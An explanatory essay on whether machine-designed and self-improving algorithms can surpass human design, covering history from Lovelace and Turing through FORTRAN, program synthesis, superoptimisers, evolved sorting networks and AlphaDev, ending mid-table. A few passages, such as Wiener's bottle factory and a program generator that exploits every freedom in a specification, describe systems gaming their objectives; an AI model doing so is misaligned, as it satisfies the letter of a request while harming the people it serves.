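# Can machine-designed and self-improving algorithms surpass human design?

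## What does it mean for a machine to design an algorithm better than a person?

Machine design of algorithms means using computers to produce the step-by-step procedures that computers run. Programmers have tried this since the 1950s. Since about 2022, search programs have found procedures that beat the best published human ones on some tasks with a measurable result. Some researchers also build programs that rewrite their own code, hoping that each gain will make the next one easier to find, while theorists have proved that no program can do certain things. Whether machines can surpass human designers depends a good deal on what "surpass" means, because the usual ways of measuring an algorithm often give conflicting results.

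An algorithm is a finite, exact procedure that solves every instance of a stated problem. Long multiplication is an algorithm because it works for any two whole numbers, always ends, and requires no judgement at any step. A program is one written form of an algorithm, and the same algorithm can be written in thousands of ways. A specification is a statement of what a program must do, but not how, such as "given two whole numbers, output their product". An evaluator is the procedure that checks and scores a candidate algorithm. It can be a mathematical proof, a batch of test cases or a stopwatch, and the choice matters a great deal.

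### One improvement, worked through

A complex number has the form a + b*i*, where a and b are ordinary ("real") numbers and *i* is a number whose square is −1. Engineers use complex numbers to describe waves and signals, so computers multiply them in enormous quantities. Expanding the brackets gives the rule:

(a + b*i*)(c + d*i*) = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)*i*

The specification is to take four numbers a, b, c and d and return the two numbers ac − bd and ad + bc. Following these formulas as written takes four multiplications, one subtraction and one addition.

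There is another way, which often goes by the name of Gauss's trick. Compute three products:

- P = ac
- Q = bd
- R = (a + b)(c + d)

The algorithm then returns P − Q as the real part and R − P − Q as the imaginary part. For (3 + 2*i*)(4 + 5*i*), P is 12, Q is 10 and R is 5 × 9 = 45, so the answer is 2 + 23*i*, which matches the ordinary formula. The method works for any four numbers because R expands to ac + ad + bc + bd, and subtracting ac and bd leaves ad + bc.

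Tests alone would have been weaker evidence. A faulty candidate that returns ac − b² instead of ac − bd as its first number is still right whenever b equals d, so it would pass a million tests that only multiply a complex number by itself.

The new method uses three multiplications where the old one uses four, but it needs five additions and subtractions where the old one needs two. If a multiplication takes m times as long as an addition, the old method takes as long as 4m + 2 additions and the new one as long as 3m + 5, so the new one is faster only when m is greater than 3. For a person with pencil and paper, m is well above 3. On most current processors the two operations take about the same time, so the new method is slower. It is faster again when a, b, c and d are large objects, such as numbers with thousands of digits or matrices (grids of numbers), because multiplying those takes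 far longer than adding them.

Rounding also makes a difference. Suppose a machine that keeps only three significant digits multiplies 1000 + *i* by itself. The second number of the answer should be 2000, and the four-multiplication method returns 2000. The three-multiplication method rounds 1001 down to 1000, gets a million for both P and R, and returns −1. Real computers keep around sixteen digits and lose much less accuracy, but they lose it in the same way. The proof is sound, but it applies to exact numbers, and requiring accurate answers from a machine that rounds is a different specification.

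### The senses of "better"

Counting operations is the cleanest measure because a count is a whole number that anyone can check and compare with the lowest published count. Beating that record means less if few people had tried to lower it, or if specialists knew a better method but never published it. Only a lower bound can show that a count is the best possible. A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm of a given kind can use fewer than a stated number of operations. For complex multiplication, mathematicians have proved that every scheme of this kind needs at least three multiplications.

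To show that a machine-designed algorithm runs faster than human work, it should be compared with the code experts actually use, on the same machine and the same inputs. The fastest code for a common task is usually in a library that a chip maker's engineers have tuned for years, and the version in a published paper may be much slower. Even a fair comparison can become outdated when the next chip comes out.

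An algorithm's asymptotic time complexity describes how its running time grows with the size of the input, ignoring constant factors. In school multiplication, doubling the length of both numbers quadruples the work. Around 1960, the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov conjectured that no method's running time could grow more slowly than that. Anatoly Karatsuba, a student at his seminar, found one that did within about a week. His method splits each number into a front half and a back half, uses the three products described above instead of four, and calculates each of those products in the same way. Doubling the length now only triples the work. For two numbers of 1,024 digits, this reduces the single-digit multiplications from about a million to roughly 59,000. Volker Strassen's 1969 method for multiplying matrices makes a similar saving. Kolmogorov's conjecture is a good reason to distinguish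 the best method known to experts from the best possible one. School multiplication is still faster for short numbers, because the extra additions in Karatsuba's method outweigh the saving.

For many practical problems, such as packing parcels into as few lorries as possible, nobody has a fast method that always finds the best answer. People use rules of thumb and compare them by their average score on sample inputs. A new rule has to be compared with a baseline, meaning a simpler method or earlier result, that was tuned with similar effort. It also has to be tested on fresh inputs, because a rule can fit the samples and do badly elsewhere. The average score rarely shows what the best possible score is.

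A score can also measure the wrong thing. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) wrote that a factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Each of these claims can rest on a proof or only on tests. Counts and growth rates are usually proved, while speeds and averages are measured, even when someone has proved that the program's answers are correct.

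### Three degrees of machine design

"The machine designed it" can describe very different divisions of labour, and complex multiplication shows them in miniature.

The smallest contribution a machine can make is translation. A person writes the four-multiplication formula in a readable notation, and a compiler turns it into instructions for a processor. In the 1950s people called this automatic programming, even though a person had designed the whole algorithm.

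A program can find the algorithm when a person supplies only the specification and the goal of using fewer multiplications. Suppose each product multiplies one of a, b, a + b or a − b by one of c, d, c + d or c − d. There are sixteen such products and 560 ways to choose three of them. For each choice, a short program can try every way of adding and subtracting the three products to see whether they give both ac − bd and ad + bc. An ordinary laptop would finish in a moment, and the solutions would include Gauss's trick, even if the programmer had never seen it. The same program would find no solution among the 120 pairs of products, but that wouldn't prove that two products are too few, because the program tries only these sixteen.

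A machine goes furthest when it revises its own search program, the part that does the designing. It might try different orders of search and keep whichever reached good formulas soonest. In 1950, Alan Turing expected something similar to be possible in the near future, with machines helping to write their own programs and predicting the effects of changes to their own structure. Wiener ranked game-playing machines by level. The lowest weighs its moves by fixed numbers. The next revises those numbers after studying its past games, and higher ones could revise how they revise. He saw no definite limit to the number of levels, though he thought the brain would remain superior at some level for a long time.

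### Can a machine outdo its designer?

The best-known argument that a machine cannot design a better algorithm than a person is older than the electronic computer. It comes from Ada Lovelace's *Notes by the Translator*, published in 1843 with her English version of L. F. Menabrea's account of the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage never completed. Lovelace warned readers against exaggerating the engine's powers. In Note G, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints, she wrote that it has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people know how to order it to perform.

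How much Lovelace's remark rules out depends on what a programmer must know to give an order. The search through 560 combinations meets her condition, since the programmer knows exactly how to order each trial but does not know which formula will result. Read strictly, her remark is true of every program ever written and leaves open whether a program can find an algorithm that no person has found.

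In his 1950 reply to Lovelace, Turing quoted the physicist Douglas Hartree and agreed that the evidence available to her gave her no reason to think machines could originate anything, but he denied that this showed they could not. The Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital machine, including one that could originate something, if such a machine existed. To the objection that machines never do anything really new, Turing answered that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught. To the objection that machines can never surprise us, he answered that they often surprised him, mostly because he had worked out what to expect hastily and carelessly.

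Surprise is weak evidence, since bugs surprise people too. Turing's explanation of the mistake is a better argument. People assume that a mind knows all the consequences of a fact as soon as it knows the fact, so they see no merit in working them out. For example, Gauss's trick follows from the rules for expanding brackets that children learn in school, but most people who know the rules have never noticed it.

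W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early theorist of self-regulating machines, asked in a 1952 paper, "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?", whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it. The traditional argument from design for the existence of God assumes that it cannot. According to the editor's introduction to a reprint of Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), he answered that it can, provided the designer builds the machine to use information from its own experience. The true designer is then the person together with the environment that supplies the information.

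Ashby's 1956 essay gives the mechanism. It treats solving a problem as selecting the right answer from all the possible ones. "Nothing is easier than the generation of new ideas", he wrote, since a kaleidoscope or a noisy vacuum tube will produce them in any quantity. The critic replies that a machine can select only what its designer built it to select. Ashby compared this critic to a medieval engineer who is sure that no machine can put out more work than a man puts in. Yet a stoker with a shovel keeps a whole factory running, because his small effort releases the much larger energy of the coal. Selection can also work in two stages, with a small choice leading to a larger one. In Ashby's example, he chooses between two plumbers, which is a selection of one bit (a single yes-or-no decision). His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection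 of 15.6 bits.

Ashby's working example was the Homeostat, a device made of four interacting electrical boxes, each with a needle. Whenever the needles failed to settle at the centre, the machine changed its internal connections, drawing on some 300,000 random combinations, until they did. Ashby had set the condition for success, which today would be called the evaluator, and left the machine to find a combination that met it.

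All this works only if a right answer is easier to recognise than to produce and the search ends in reasonable time. Ashby's example shows how hard the second condition can be to meet. He reckoned that a short trigonometric equation of thirteen symbols takes 73 binary choices to specify, and that collisions among the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce the right sequence over a hundred thousand times a second. But somebody still has to pick it out, and a checker testing a billion candidates a second would need about 300,000 years to cover all the possibilities. The secretary manages her 15.6-bit selection because the directory is in alphabetical order, so she can skip nearly all of it. Ashby knew of this difficulty and discussed ways round it, but a selection-amplifier is of little use without some such order to exploit.

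By the end of the decade, IBM had a program that played checkers (draughts), and Wiener described how such programs learn. They score each possible move by weighted factors such as pieces gained and mobility, and from time to time they stop playing and work out which weights would have best fitted the games they won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this they were markedly better than the people who had programmed them, though still clumsy in the endgame. He concluded that machines can and do "transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this made them both effective and dangerous. He conceded that the list of factors was fixed in advance, but claimed that the machines' tactics and weighting were original. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper clipping on his warnings, headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil".

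Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, answered in *Science* that September. *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, on Today in Science History, quotes him as saying that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions the machine seems to show are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules.

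Samuel, whose checkers program was Wiener's best evidence, rejected Wiener's conclusion. They were arguing at least partly about different things. Wiener was concerned with how well a machine performs and whether anyone can follow it in time, and a checkers score is the right kind of evidence for those questions. It has no bearing on Samuel's point, which was about where a machine's aims come from. Wiener had already conceded part of Samuel's case by allowing that, in principle, people may never build a machine whose behaviour they cannot eventually understand. But he worried that this understanding might come long after the machine had finished its task.

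## What did automatic programming achieve before machine learning?

The meaning of "automatic programming" has changed almost every decade. In the 1940s it meant using machinery to punch paper tape, which had been done by hand. In the 1950s it meant compilers, and by the 1970s researchers were using it for program synthesis, the construction of a program from a specification or from examples of its behaviour. The software engineer David Parnas traced this history in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), which explained why nobody could trust the software for the planned American missile shield. He concluded that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time. This is slightly unfair to the synthesis research, where the machine sometimes chose the algorithm, but it describes the commercial successes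 well.

### What FORTRAN had to prove

Before 1954 nearly all programmers wrote machine instructions or a shorthand for them. Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, recalled that most automatic programming systems imitated a more convenient computer than the real one. These systems slowed the machine by a factor of five or ten, and programmers had concluded that nobody could automate efficient programming.

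The older systems' inefficiency was hard to notice because computers did floating-point arithmetic (arithmetic on numbers with a movable decimal point) through slow subroutines, which took up most of the running time. IBM's new 704 did this arithmetic in hardware, about ten times faster, so any inefficiency would be noticeable. Backus, who led the FORTRAN project at IBM, believed customers might reject the compiler if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones. But customers also had a strong reason to want it, since programming and debugging made up as much as three-quarters of the cost of running a computer centre.

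Much of the compiler's ingenuity went into handling tables of numbers. In FORTRAN, A(I,J) means the number in row I and column J. Memory stores the columns one after another, so if each column holds 20 numbers, A(I,J) is at position I + 20(J − 1). The obvious translation does that multiplication at every reference. But when a loop raises J by one each time, the next number is 20 places further on, so a good programmer would just add 20. The compiler did the same if the programmer had written the loop with FORTRAN's DO statement.

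The 704 also had only three index registers, the fast storage cells that hold such positions. The compiler first wrote the program for an imaginary machine with unlimited index registers. It then estimated how often each part would run by simulating the program, using random numbers to choose each branch. Finally, it fitted the program to the three real registers, starting with the most frequently used parts, so that most of the extra loading and storing happened in parts that rarely ran.

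*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes a job in which a programmer who had taken a one-day course wrote 47 statements in four hours, and the compiler turned them into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. He guessed that coding the job by hand might have taken three days and would not have made the program appreciably faster. This is an estimate for a single job, and the team admitted that an example chosen by the people who built a system is seldom a good measure of it. Backus and Heising (1964) claimed that users who wrote their loops with DO statements and added no wasted steps of their own usually got programs that compared well with hand-coded ones. The first FORTRAN programs ranged from about 10 statements to well over 1,000, or up to 7,500 machine instructions.

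By 1957 the FORTRAN compiler could produce code that rivalled expert work and often astonished the people who had built it. Backus recalled rearrangements that the team would not have thought of as programmers, although whoever had written the relevant section of the compiler could explain them. But the compiler could not choose the method of calculation. In one of the team's own examples, the FORTRAN program computes C0 + C1x + C2x² + C3x³ as C0 + x(C1 + x(C2 + xC3)), which takes three multiplications instead of five. The programmer had to supply this shorter form, known as Horner's rule.

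### Reading a program off a proof

A machine that starts from a specification has to find the method itself. Barstow's *A Perspective on Automatic Programming* cites work from 1969 in which Cordell Green, and separately Richard Waldinger and Richard Lee, used theorem provers to write programs. They treated the specification as a theorem that for every input, there exists an output with the required property. If the proof is constructive, meaning that it shows how to find the output, it contains a program.

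Take the larger of two numbers x and y. The theorem is that for every x and y there is a number z such that z ≥ x, z ≥ y, and z equals either x or y. A prover can proceed like this:

1. Try z = x. Two of the three conditions now hold automatically, and the third becomes x ≥ y. So x is a correct output whenever x ≥ y.
2. Try z = y. By the same reasoning, y is a correct output whenever y ≥ x.
3. For any two numbers, x ≥ y or y ≥ x. One of the two cases therefore always applies, and the theorem holds.

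Besides finding the proof, the prover only has to record what it substituted for z. This record gives the program: if x ≥ y, return x; otherwise return y. A proof by contradiction would leave nothing to record, because it would show only that z must exist.

In *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis* (1980), Zohar Manna and Waldinger added mathematical induction, which produces programs that repeat steps. For example, to prove that every non-empty list of numbers has a largest member, we start with a list of one number, which is the largest. For a longer list, we assume that the theorem holds for shorter lists, so the numbers after the first have a largest member, and we compare that member with the first number. Where the proof relies on the shorter list, the program calls itself on that list.

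The choice of induction can determine which algorithm a proof yields. One proof that every list can be sorted removes an item, sorts the rest and inserts the item in its place. It yields insertion sort, which typically takes about four times as long when the list is twice as long. Another proof sorts the two halves separately and merges them. It yields merge sort, which is far faster on long lists. Both prove the same theorem, so a prover could in principle find an algorithm that its user had never thought of.

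These theorem provers produced programs of only a few lines. *Approaches to Automatic Programming* (Rich and Waters, 1992) explains that many inference rules apply at every step of a proof, so the number of paths grows exponentially with the proof's length. The search also does not favour proofs that yield faster programs. Superoptimisers and genetic programming avoid this second problem because they run candidate programs and score them. No procedure can settle every such theorem, even with unlimited time, but the searches became unmanageable long before that limit mattered. Designers usually resorted to asking the user for hints, but people who want to avoid programming are unlikely to want to guide a proof.

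### Borrowing what programmers know

Another way to keep the search short was to give the machine knowledge of programming techniques, as Green's PSI project did in the 1970s. Barstow's part of the project, PECOS, used about 400 rules about things such as how to store a set, and it could turn abstract descriptions of simple sorting and graph algorithms into working code.

Many later systems worked by applying transformation rules to programs. Each rule replaces code that matches a pattern and meets certain conditions with other code, usually code that computes the same thing. Rich and Waters worked through an example with a program that finds the value of a number written in base eight, where the digits 1, 3, 2 mean 1 × 64 + 3 × 8 + 2 = 90. The starting program is a single line that multiplies each digit by the right power of eight and adds up the results. One group of rules expands it into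 two loops, the first listing the products and the second adding them. Another rule merges the loops. The last rule replaces the powers of eight with a running total, which the program multiplies by eight before adding each new digit, so for 1, 3, 2 the total goes from 1 to 11 to 90.

That last step is Horner's rule again, which FORTRAN's users had to write out themselves. Here a person had put it in the system's library. Reaching it takes about a dozen rule applications for one line of code, and at each step the system could have applied many other rules. Some of the wrong choices look attractive. Simplifying the powers of eight on their own, for instance, is normally sensible, but here it would have stopped Horner's rule from matching later. Transformation systems therefore had much the same trouble as theorem provers.

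Douglas Smith's KIDS, which he described in a 1990 paper, dealt with the problem by dividing the work between the user and the system. The user picked an overall strategy, such as divide and conquer, and chose which optimisations to apply where, while KIDS did the detailed reasoning. Smith's example was placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. He reported deriving dozens of programs with KIDS. They are probably the best evidence from this period that a machine could do a substantial part of algorithm design, though it needed guidance from someone who understood algorithms.

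In the Programmer's Apprentice project at MIT, Rich and Waters gave up the goal of full automation. Their editor, KBEmacs, had a library of standard program fragments with gaps to fill, which they called clichés. In their demonstration, a programmer typed five commands and got 55 lines of Ada code that printed a report of equipment repairs. Much of that code was already in a library entry called "simple report". This saved the programmer work, but the design came from whoever had written the library.

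### Programs from examples

Early attempts to infer programs from examples were mostly ad hoc until Phillip Summers gave the subject a theory in 1977. He looked for a pattern across examples of increasing size. Suppose a user wants the last item of a list and gives three examples: (A) gives A, (A B) gives B, and (A B C) gives C. The answers are the first item of the list, the first item left after removing one, and the first item left after removing two. Each formula after the first is the previous one applied to the list without its first item. This pattern yields a recursive program that returns the item if the list has only one, and otherwise drops the first item and starts again.

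Generating programs from examples works for small functions on lists. Rich and Waters gave six examples for their base-eight program and pointed out that the examples left much unspecified, including how to handle plus signs, leading zeros, and two numbers separated by a blank. They judged that the technique was mainly of theoretical interest, except possibly in narrow domains where the range of programs is already small.

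One form of automatic programming became a mass-market product in FlashFill, which Microsoft added to Excel 2013. When a user types "J. Smith" beside a cell containing "Smith, John", FlashFill offers to fill in the rest of the column in the same way. Sumit Gulwani, who devised the method, designed a small language of operations for cutting and joining text. FlashFill searches this language for programs that fit the examples and ranks the simpler ones higher. The programs are short, and the user can see a wrong guess in the column and correct it.

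### Why progress stalled

By the mid-1980s, several researchers thought the field had been concentrating on the wrong part of the job. In *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming* (1985), Robert Balzer argued that automatic programming includes obtaining a specification and checking that it matches what the user meant, as well as translating it. His group had designed GIST, a specification language meant to be as expressive as English. In 1992, Rich and Waters reported that nobody had yet built a complete compiler for it.

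Even tiny specifications are easy to get wrong. If the example above left out the condition that z must equal x or y, a program that added the absolute values of the two numbers would count as correct. The base-eight program's specification in logic is a few dense lines of symbols, which are harder to read than the program itself. Rich and Waters admitted that it is far from obvious that those lines describe the value of a base-eight number.

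They thought a complete specification was impossible for ordinary software. For a cash machine, it is easy to specify that the customer inserts a card, enters a password and chooses an amount, but someone must also decide what happens when the line to the bank fails, how to guard the passwords against the bank's own staff, and what every screen looks like. They compared a specification to a contract, which works only if both sides act in good faith. A program generator that exploits every freedom in the wording would behave like Wiener's bottle factory, which ruins its owner by doing what he asked for.

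Human programmers manage because they know what the client is likely to want. Barstow, who worked for the oil-services company Schlumberger, studied the 50- to 200-page FORTRAN programs its engineers used to interpret borehole measurements. Only about a quarter of the calculating code dealt with the central formulas, and the rest handled special situations such as impossible results. He concluded that algorithm design, the main concern of most automatic programming research, was not the hard part of programming in this field.

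One of Barstow's cases has seven equations in seven unknowns. A computer could solve them directly, but a borehole expert would not, because two of the equations are only rough approximations. The expert works out the solid rock first from the more reliable instruments and deals with the fluids separately, a method that does not appear in the equations. Barstow's team had earlier built a system, φ0, that turned sets of equations into programs, but it was never widely used, mainly because it could handle only equations.

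Some researchers were more hopeful. Barstow proposed building systems for one field at a time and giving them an expert's knowledge of it. Database query systems had already had modest success. By 1992, according to Rich and Waters, they let people without programming skills produce their own reports and had completely taken over in simple applications. Rich and Waters also thought that a machine could help with the specification. In a demonstration of their Requirements Apprentice, an analyst describing a university library defined one operation that removed a book by its ISBN and another that removed all books with a given ISBN. The program inferred that the two were identical and reported a conflict, and the analyst realised that "book" had meant both a title and a copy of it.

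In algorithm design, a problem such as sorting a list or multiplying two matrices can be specified in a line or two, and everyone agrees on the specification. The main obstacle for such problems was the size of the search. The diagnosis that specification was the main obstacle comes from accounting systems, cash machines and oil wells.

In 1992 Rich and Waters considered conversation in English far beyond the artificial intelligence of the day, and saw no sign of a system with expert knowledge of every field. With the language models of 2025 and 2026, a user can describe an ordinary program in everyday English, and the model supplies much of what a programmer or an accountant would take for granted, having learned it from text that such people wrote. Unlike the higher-level languages in Parnas's series, English has no fixed meaning, and the same request can produce two programs that behave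 differently.

The specification is still incomplete, though. In "vibe coding", a term that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025, people describe what they want, run whatever the model writes and ask for changes, often without reading the code. This is close to the back-and-forth that Rich and Waters said programming would always need. It works well for fixing faults that are visible on the screen. But the model also has to fill in details that the user never mentioned, such as who can read the customer records, and someone who only runs the program may never notice a bad choice.

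## What did search find before language models?

Ashby's approach of generating candidates and selecting the right one needs no proof rules or library of programming knowledge, but there may be far too many candidates to check.

### The size of program space

This program puts the numbers in two of a processor's registers, a and b, in ascending order, with the help of a spare register s:

1. Copy a into s.
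2. Compare a with b.
3. If a was greater, copy b into a.
4. If a was greater, copy s into b.

Programmers call this a compare-and-swap. In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2024) searched for short sorting programs made only of copy, compare, copy-if-less and copy-if-greater instructions. With three registers there are 21 such instructions, and so 194,481 programs of four instructions. Sorting three numbers takes at least 11 instructions and a fourth register, which raises the number of possible instructions at each step to 42. That makes about 7 × 10¹⁷ programs, and a computer testing a billion a second would need about 23 years to try them all. For four numbers, the shortest program has 20 instructions, and the same computer would need more than 10²⁰ years.

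The size of the search space would matter less if programs similar to a good one were usually good too. In Wiener's checkers example, a small change to the weights changes the play slightly, so a learning program can improve the weights gradually. A small change to a program is more likely to break it. The four-step program above can have one instruction changed in 80 ways, 20 for each instruction, and every one of them stops it from sorting. For example, if the first step copies b instead of a into s, the program turns 2, 1 into 1, 1. Longer programs with wasted steps still work after some changes, but a search that changes one instruction at a time gets little guidance towards better programs.

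### Friedberg's learning machine

Richard Friedberg ran into this at IBM in 1958. He simulated a small computer whose program had 64 instructions of 14 bits each, so roughly 10²⁷⁰ programs were possible. The machine kept two alternative instructions for each position and ran one of them. Friedberg described a learning procedure that tried many programs and chose, for each position, the instruction most often associated with success. It also occasionally replaced an instruction at random.

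According to *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959), Friedberg's machine made several hundred thousand errors before its first success on one of the simplest tasks he could think of. A task made of two such parts would take several hundred thousand times as long, perhaps a million hours of computing, because if each part has one chance in N of being right, both are right together only once in N² trials. With an evaluator that could recognise each correct part separately, the search would need only about 2N trials.

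The scores were meant to provide that kind of partial credit, but an instruction is rarely useful by itself. Step 4 of the compare-and-swap is useful only when step 1 has saved the right number. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, reported that Friedberg's machine took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Changing one instruction at a time kept it among equally useless programs, whereas random trials covered a wider range.

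Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) drew a more hopeful conclusion in the second part of *A Learning Machine*. After improving the machine and comparing it with versions that had no scoring, they found that scoring individual instructions could help. Minsky replied that the improvements had only brought the machine to slightly worse than chance, and that they worked by making the search more random. His objection seems right, since random trial was the baseline that the scoring had to beat. Friedberg and his colleagues had more success when they divided a problem into parts and tackled them in order of difficulty, but this requires a person to know the parts.

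### Superoptimisers

A superoptimiser is a program that searches for the shortest or fastest instruction sequence that computes a given function. The first, presented in *Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987), tried every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on. Its first match was therefore the shortest program possible with the instructions allowed.

Massalin's main example is the signum function, which returns −1 for a negative number, 0 for zero and 1 for a positive number. A C compiler turned it into nine instructions for Motorola's 68020 processor. Most programmers would write about eight, with comparisons and jumps, and clever ones could manage six. The superoptimiser found a version with four instructions and no jumps.

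The trick uses the carry flag, a single bit that records whether the last addition or subtraction overflowed. The input is x, and y is a second register that can start with any value.

| Instruction | x = −5 | x = 0 | x = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add x to itself | carry 1 | carry 0 | carry 0 |
| Subtract y and the carry from y | y = −1, carry 1 | y = 0, carry 0 | y = 0, carry 0 |
| Replace x with 0 − x − carry | carry 1 | carry 0 | carry 1 |
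| Add y and the carry to y | y = −1 | y = 0 | y = 1 |

The first instruction doubles x, which moves its top bit, the one that marks a negative number, into the carry flag. The second uses that flag to set y to −1 if x was negative and 0 otherwise, whatever y held before. The third sets the carry flag if x was not zero. The fourth doubles y and adds the carry, which gives −2 + 1 for a negative number, 0 + 0 for zero and 0 + 1 for a positive number.

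Massalin first checked each candidate by comparing its logical formula with that of the original program. This method tested about 40 candidates a second, enough to search programs of up to three instructions. Running candidates on a few chosen inputs raised the rate to 50,000 a second, because almost every wrong program fails on the first or second input. The superoptimiser also skipped any program containing a sequence that a shorter one could replace, since such a program can't be optimal. It could then search programs of up to 12 instructions in several hours, but only with a restricted set of instructions.

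The formula check was too slow and took too much memory for most functions of interest, so Massalin dropped it and inspected the survivors by hand. For signum, the tests were −1000, 0, 456 and then every whole number from −1024 to 1024. They left out the most negative number a register can hold, which becomes zero when doubled, so they could not show that the four instructions handle it. The instructions do, because the carry from the doubling is still set at the third step.

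*Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) reintroduced proofs of correctness and abandoned exhaustive search. Its system, STOKE, changes a program at random, for instance by replacing an instruction or swapping two. It scores each version on how many output bits are wrong and, in a later phase, on how long the instructions should take to run, with lower scores being better. STOKE always accepts a change that lowers the score. It sometimes accepts one that raises the score, which lets the search escape some dead ends. The probability of accepting such a change falls exponentially with the size of the increase. At the published setting, it is 37% for an increase of 10 and under 1% for an increase of 50.

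STOKE could run nearly 500,000 tests a second but fewer than 100 proofs, so it sent a candidate to a theorem prover only after the candidate had passed all the tests, normally 32. The prover looked for a starting state in which the candidate and the original gave different results. If there was none, the two were equivalent on every input. If the prover found one, STOKE added that state as a new test to catch the same mistake in later candidates.

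The best-known result is a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. STOKE's version has 11 instructions, selected from a large share of the nearly 400 kinds the processor offers. It ran 1.6 times as fast as the output of the gcc compiler and slightly faster than an expert's hand-written code. The compiler had translated four multiplications literally, while STOKE's version did the same work with one hardware instruction. Schkufza and colleagues believed that no faster program existed for that processor, but a random search cannot prove this, whereas an exhaustive search can.

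STOKE's success depended on how well partial credit guided its search. When a candidate program computed the right value but left it in the wrong register, STOKE penalized it only slightly. Without that rule, the search for the OpenSSL routine did barely better than pure random search in the same time. The rule did not help with rounding a number up to the next power of two. The right answer has a single 1 bit, so a program that always returns zero is wrong by only one bit and scores as nearly correct.

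STOKE also could not rewrite loops. *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018) describes a search that could. This search found one five-instruction program in less than a thousandth of the roughly 400 million trials that exhaustive search would take. It also found sorting programs that met a strict time limit on the training lists, but none passed every test within the same limit on lists of up to 100,001 items.

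### Evolving networks and programs

A sorting network is a list of compare-and-swap operations, called comparators, that run in the same order whatever the input numbers are. Sorting networks suit search because deleting or moving a comparator always leaves a network that runs, and usually one that still sorts many inputs. People had reduced the number of comparators used to sort 16 numbers from 65 in 1962 to 60 in 1969, when Milton Green set the record.

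In 1990 Daniel Hillis used the Connection Machine, a massively parallel computer he had designed, to evolve 65,536 sorting networks at once. The better networks survived and exchanged parts with their neighbours, an example of evolutionary search. His first runs stalled at networks of 65 comparators that sorted nearly all inputs. Hillis then let the test inputs evolve too, scoring each group of inputs by how many networks failed on it. When a weakness became common among the networks, inputs that exposed it spread, and the number of comparators fell to 61.

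That was still one more than Green's record, and Hillis had started every network with 32 comparators from Green's design. Five years later, Hugues Juillé used another population-based search to find a network that sorts 13 numbers with 45 comparators, one fewer than the best human-designed network. It is easy to check that such a network works. A network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones sorts everything, so 8,192 tests are enough to prove that a 13-input network is correct.

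John Koza's genetic programming, which he set out in a 1992 book, applies evolution to whole programs. It represents each program as a tree. For example, ac − bd is a subtraction with a multiplication on each branch. Two programs breed by exchanging branches, and the offspring always run, though most work worse than their parents. Koza's system did not change its own breeding rules, unlike Douglas Lenat's EURISKO of the early 1980s, which could also revise its rules of search.

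Koza's group called a result "human-competitive" if it met at least one of eight criteria, such as matching a patented invention, being publishable in its own right or winning a regulated contest against people. By 2003 they had counted 36 such results, many of them electrical circuits, and 21 of the 36 duplicated or infringed existing patents. One result was a network that sorted seven numbers with 16 comparators, two fewer than a network patented in 1962. But Robert Floyd and Donald Knuth had shown in the 1960s that 16 is the minimum. A rediscovered design can therefore count as human-competitive, which is good evidence that the search works but no evidence that it surpasses the best human design.

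### AlphaDev's sorting game

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a DeepMind search program that improved code in everyday use. AlphaDev is adapted from AlphaZero, the company's program for chess and Go, much as AlphaTensor had been for matrix multiplication. It uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, to play a game in which each move adds one instruction to a program. The unfinished program is run on test inputs, and AlphaDev is rewarded for correct outputs and for either shortness or speed.

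A neural network suggests which instructions to try and predicts how well the finished program will do, and a tree search uses both to choose the next instruction. The prediction is a learned form of partial credit, which Friedberg's scores did not provide. In the hardest cases AlphaDev examined 12 million programs, while a random search modelled on STOKE examined 31 trillion. But when Mankowitz and colleagues started the random search from a good existing program, it matched AlphaDev on lists of three, four and five numbers and used less computing.

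The human benchmark program for sorting three numbers had 18 instructions: three to load the numbers, twelve for three compare-and-swaps and three to store the results. AlphaDev found a program with 17. For four numbers it matched the human benchmark of 28 instructions, and for five it reduced the count from 46 to 42.

The saving for three numbers comes from removing an unnecessary copy. After the first compare-and-swap, the second number, B, is no greater than the third, C. The program then finds M, the smaller of C and the first number, A, and has to put the smaller of M and B in first place. The standard code copies M there before comparing it with B. But if M is less than B, it is also less than C, so M must be A, which is already in first place. If M isn't less than B, then B goes there instead. Ullrich and Hack note that the usual compiler techniques cannot make this kind of saving,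 because it depends on reasoning about what the values mean.

DeepMind's engineers translated the new routines into C++, and the maintainers of libc++, a standard library used by millions of people, accepted them. Larger sorts call these small ones repeatedly. The supplement by Mankowitz and colleagues gives the change in running time for the library's sort function:

| Processor and type of number | 5 items | 16 items | 262,144 items |
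|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Skylake, 32-bit integers | −71% | −9% | −1.0% |
| ARMv8, 32-bit integers | −61% | −5% | −1.7% |
| AMD Zen 2, 32-bit integers | −70% | −3% | no clear change |
| Intel Skylake, floating-point | −71% | +2% | +1.2% |

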